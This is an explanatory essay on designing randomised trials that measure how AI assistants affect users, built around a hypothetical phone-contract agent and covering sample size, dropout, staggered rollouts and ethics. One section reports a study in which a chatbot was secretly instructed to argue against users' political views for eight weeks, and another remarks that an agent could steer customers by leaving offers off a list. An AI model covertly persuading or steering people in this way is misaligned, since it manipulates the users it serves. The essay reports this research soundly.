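For the first four weeks, everyone uses the website and answers a short weekly survey. People who lose interest can leave before the groups are formed. A program then randomly assigns the rest, keeping each household together so that nobody in the website group can borrow a partner's assistant.

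The company decides which outcomes to measure before the trial starts and publishes them. The main outcome is how many of ten bad clauses a participant finds without help in a set of mock contracts. Participants take this test before assignment and again after one, six and 12 months, with new contracts each time. The company also records how much money they save, how long they spend on each switch and whether they open the contract before approving it. Naming one main outcome matters because a trial with ten independent outcomes and no real effect has a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

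After 12 months, the company withdraws the assistant, and three months later everyone takes the test again. If the assistant group did worse at month 12 but has caught up by month 15, the loss was temporary.

The analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never opened the assistant, an approach called intention to treat. Leaving out the non-users would mean comparing keen users in one group with everyone in the other. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app with students, used this method. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but more steeply among students with the app. Without a control group, the whole fall would have seemed to be due to the app.

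### How many people to recruit

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, that gives 392 people per group. If scores on the clause test have a standard deviation of 2.5, the trial can detect a difference of half a clause out of ten. If a quarter of participants drop out, the company has to recruit 392 / 0.75, or about 523 people per group.

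Dropout varies widely between studies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, kept 2,566 of 3,160 people (81%) through an eight-week trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, reached only 439 of 1,182 participants (37%) again about a year later. With dropout as high as in the second study, the phone company would need about 1,055 people per group.

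Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when people leave because of what happened to them. Suppose 500 people use the assistant and 100 of them end up with a bad contract. If 60 of those 100 leave, along with 80 of the other 400, only 40 of the remaining 360 have a bad contract. The company would report a bad-contract rate of 11% instead of 20%. It can reduce this bias by asking participants at the start for permission to keep checking their bills if they leave.

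People who stay in the trial but don't use the assistant also reduce the measured effect. If only 60% of the assistant group use it, and it affects only them, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to an average of 0.12 across the group. The company would then need 392 / 0.6², or about 1,090, people per group before allowing for dropout.

A company can run a smaller trial if it tests people beforehand. If scores before and after have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required number of people by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, a trial needs about 200 people per group instead of 392. This adjustment probably explains how Velez and colleagues could detect a shift of only 0.034 standard deviations. Without it, a trial would need about 13,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

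Many trials are much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial with 55 people in each of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. Finding no significant effect in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is harmless.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

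Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

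The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation shifted 21%. The 95% interval for the 1% figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so that figure alone doesn't show that covert persuasion changed any votes.

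The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and later added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned.

The persuasion was also weak when it did reach people. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This calculation assumes that the secret instructions affected only people who had such a conversation. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one, which may help explain the gap.

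The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder might lose users. But a determined company might also persuade people more than the study did, because the chatbot's instructions were restrained and participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. The payments and suggested topics, however, gave the chatbot more openings to persuade than ordinary use would, which would tend to overstate the effect.

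The trial tested a chatbot. An agent could also influence people by what it does, for example by leaving an offer off the list it shows a customer, but the trial did not measure how well that would work.

### Why short and long studies disagree

A short persuasion experiment ensures that people hear the argument, and usually measures their views straight afterwards. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers did. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that effects like these have not appeared outside studies. The eight-week trial suggests one explanation: few people have such conversations unless a researcher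 asks them to.

Effects can also fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues told people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised it moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later the difference had shrunk by about 40%, to 0.101.

Other effects grow with time, and a short study will underestimate them. Suppose 2% of the contracts the assistant suggests contain a bad clause, and customers who read such a contract always find the clause. If they read 90% of contracts in the first month but only 40% in the twelfth, they accept a bad clause in 0.2% of switches at first and in 1.2% later. A one-month trial would miss most of the harm. It could also miss benefits if people need several weeks to learn which jobs to give an agent.

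Two studies of companion chatbots reached different results, and it is hard to tell why. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained use over a year predicted lower well-being. The harm may take longer than three weeks to develop, or people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbots more, since participants in the year-long study chose how much to use them. Nearly two thirds of those participants also dropped out. The study corrected for dropout statistically, but such a correction cannot replace random assignment.

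### Software developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial with software developers tested tools that are now old, but its design is still a useful example. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks in projects they knew well, 246 in total. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. The phone company should therefore get its figures for time and money from records instead of asking customers to estimate them.

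Randomly assigning tasks, rather than people, to be done with or without AI lets researchers compare each developer's work under both conditions, so a trial can be useful with few people. But this design can't show whether AI erodes a developer's skills, because every developer works both with and without it.

The result was also uncertain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. The range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more, with a 66–79% probability of a slowdown.

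METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR calls these results an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In a survey, 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

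METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Suppose AI reduces the time by 5% on half of a developer's tasks and by 60% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The overall saving is 32.5%, but if the developer keeps the second half out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

The trials that followed or compared users differ in how much they say about agents:

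| Trial | What people used | Comparison | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | A coding agent | A chatbot that gave short snippets | One session |
| METR, 2025 | Any AI tools, mainly a code editor with chat and an agent | No AI | Tasks of about two hours |
| METR, from August 2025 | Any AI tools, increasingly agents | No AI | Separate tasks over several months |
| Velez and colleagues | A chatbot | The same chatbot without secret instructions | Eight weeks |
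| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | A companion chatbot | Word games | Three weeks |

The phone company needs to know about people who have an agent run their errands for months, and none of these trials followed such people. Productivity research has a similar gap. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews studies with results ranging from a 14–15% gain for customer-support staff to 56% faster coding, and notes that they all tested tools that complete text or hold conversations.

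### When people won't go without AI

Trials that include a group without AI are becoming difficult to run. Some people refuse to join, and others join but secretly use a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues report remedies from their interviewees, such as lending participants laptops that block AI websites, or letting people admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Balepur and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their comparison group a limited chatbot.

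Another answer is to give everyone AI and randomise which version they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design measures the gain from one model to the next, but not the total effect of AI. Giving everyone the same task also prevents people from holding tasks back, though the task may not resemble their usual work.

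The phone company could instead invite a random half of its customers to try the assistant, while leaving everyone free to use it. If 50% of the invited customers and 10% of the others use it, the invitation raises use by 40 percentage points. Dividing the difference in average outcomes between the two groups by 0.4 gives the average effect on people who use the assistant because of the invitation, provided that the invitation affects outcomes only through use of the assistant. The trial would need more than six times as many people as one in which everybody followed their assignment.

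Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but not with people who declined to take part. Customers who distrust AI may never volunteer, and they may also read contracts most carefully. The company can compare participants with its other customers on age, past switches and spending, and give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the trial. This doesn't correct for differences it hasn't measured.

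Participants also know whether they have the assistant, and their expectations may change how they behave. The company can't hide the assistant from them, but it can keep whoever grades the clause tests from knowing which group each person was in.

### Exposing people to a suspected harm

If the company suspects that the assistant makes users careless, it needs a good reason to give the assistant to 523 people for a year. The trial is easier to justify when the assistant is already on sale and nobody knows whether it does harm, because customers outside the trial face the same risk without anyone measuring it.

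How easily researchers can undo the harm matters too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots increased belief in the theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. The phone company can also undo some harm by refunding customers who signed bad contracts, but explaining the experiment afterwards won't restore a skill that someone has lost.

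The company can reduce the risk by testing a remedy. Every customer gets the assistant as sold, but a randomly chosen half must also confirm the minimum term and cancellation fee before each order. If that half finds more bad clauses after a year, the company has evidence that the checks reduce carelessness, and it hasn't made anyone's service worse. However, this trial can't show whether customers would have done better without the assistant.

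Before they agree to take part, participants should know that the assistant may make mistakes with real contracts and that they can leave without losing a refund. Someone outside the company should check each group's results during the trial and stop it if losses pass a limit set in advance. If the assistant will manage the phones of other adults in the household, the company also needs their permission, since the person who signed up can't consent for them.

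### A product that changes during the trial

If an assistant is updated every three weeks, a 12-month trial covers about 17 versions of it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had seen a model start refusing more requests without a change of name. If participants start at different times, some may use better versions than others for most of the trial.

The company can ask the model's provider to keep one version available for the whole trial. The result is then easier to interpret, but it applies to a version that other customers no longer use. Alternatively, the company can let the assistant change for everyone at the same time and record the version used in each session. The trial then measures the effect of using a changing service for a year, which is a sensible way to study whether people become careless.

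The results may still arrive too late. Three months of recruitment, a four-week introduction, a year of use and three months of follow-up add up to 19 months, not including the time needed to analyse the data. Publishing interim results after one and six months helps, as long as the company planned this from the start.

The trial can also produce a cheaper test for later versions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once an experiment with people has linked a system's behaviour to a harm, testers can look for that behaviour automatically. Suppose the company had randomly varied the assistant's summaries, and customers missed more bad clauses when a summary left out the minimum term. It could then check every new version's summaries for that omission within hours. The link may weaken as customers change their habits, so the company would need to repeat the experiment periodically.

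### Staggered rollouts and other designs

In a staggered rollout, a company introduces a product to some regions or groups before others, and researchers compare the early groups with those still waiting. Companies often release products this way anyway, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called these releases an underused opportunity for research at little added cost.

Suppose the assistant starts in ten regions, where the share of customers who pay an unexpected fee falls from 5.0% to 4.0%. In ten waiting regions it falls from 5.2% to 4.4%, perhaps because providers have simplified their contracts. The estimated effect of the assistant is the difference between the two changes:

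(4.0 − 5.0) − (4.4 − 5.2) = −0.2 percentage points.

Looking only at the early regions would have suggested an effect five times as large. The calculation assumes that, without the assistant, both sets of regions would have changed by the same amount. Randomising the order of the regions makes this assumption much safer than letting managers start where they expect the product to do well.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a similar comparison to study 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With agents, code review took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that timed individual programmers would probably have missed this bottleneck, because the extra work falls on their colleagues. However, the firms chose when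 to adopt the tools, so early adopters may have differed from later ones in other ways.

A rollout also needs far more people than a trial that assigns individuals, because customers in the same region resemble one another. If each of 20 regions has 500 customers and results within a region have a correlation of 0.01, the 10,000 customers provide about as much information as 1,670 independent ones. No comparison group remains once the last region has the assistant, so effects that take years to develop are hard to detect.

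| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with and without the assistant | The whole effect of having it | People may refuse to join or secretly use another AI tool |
| Trial of two versions | The effect of the difference between them | Misses any harm that both versions cause |
| Random invitation | The effect on people who accept because of it | Needs several times as many people |
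| Staggered rollout | Effects on whole regions or firms | The comparison group disappears |
| Following users without random assignment | How use and outcomes change together | Can't separate the effect of use from the reasons for it |

The company already records fees and complaints, so it can measure those in a staggered rollout at little extra cost. But to find out whether customers can still judge a contract by themselves, it needs to recruit people and test them.
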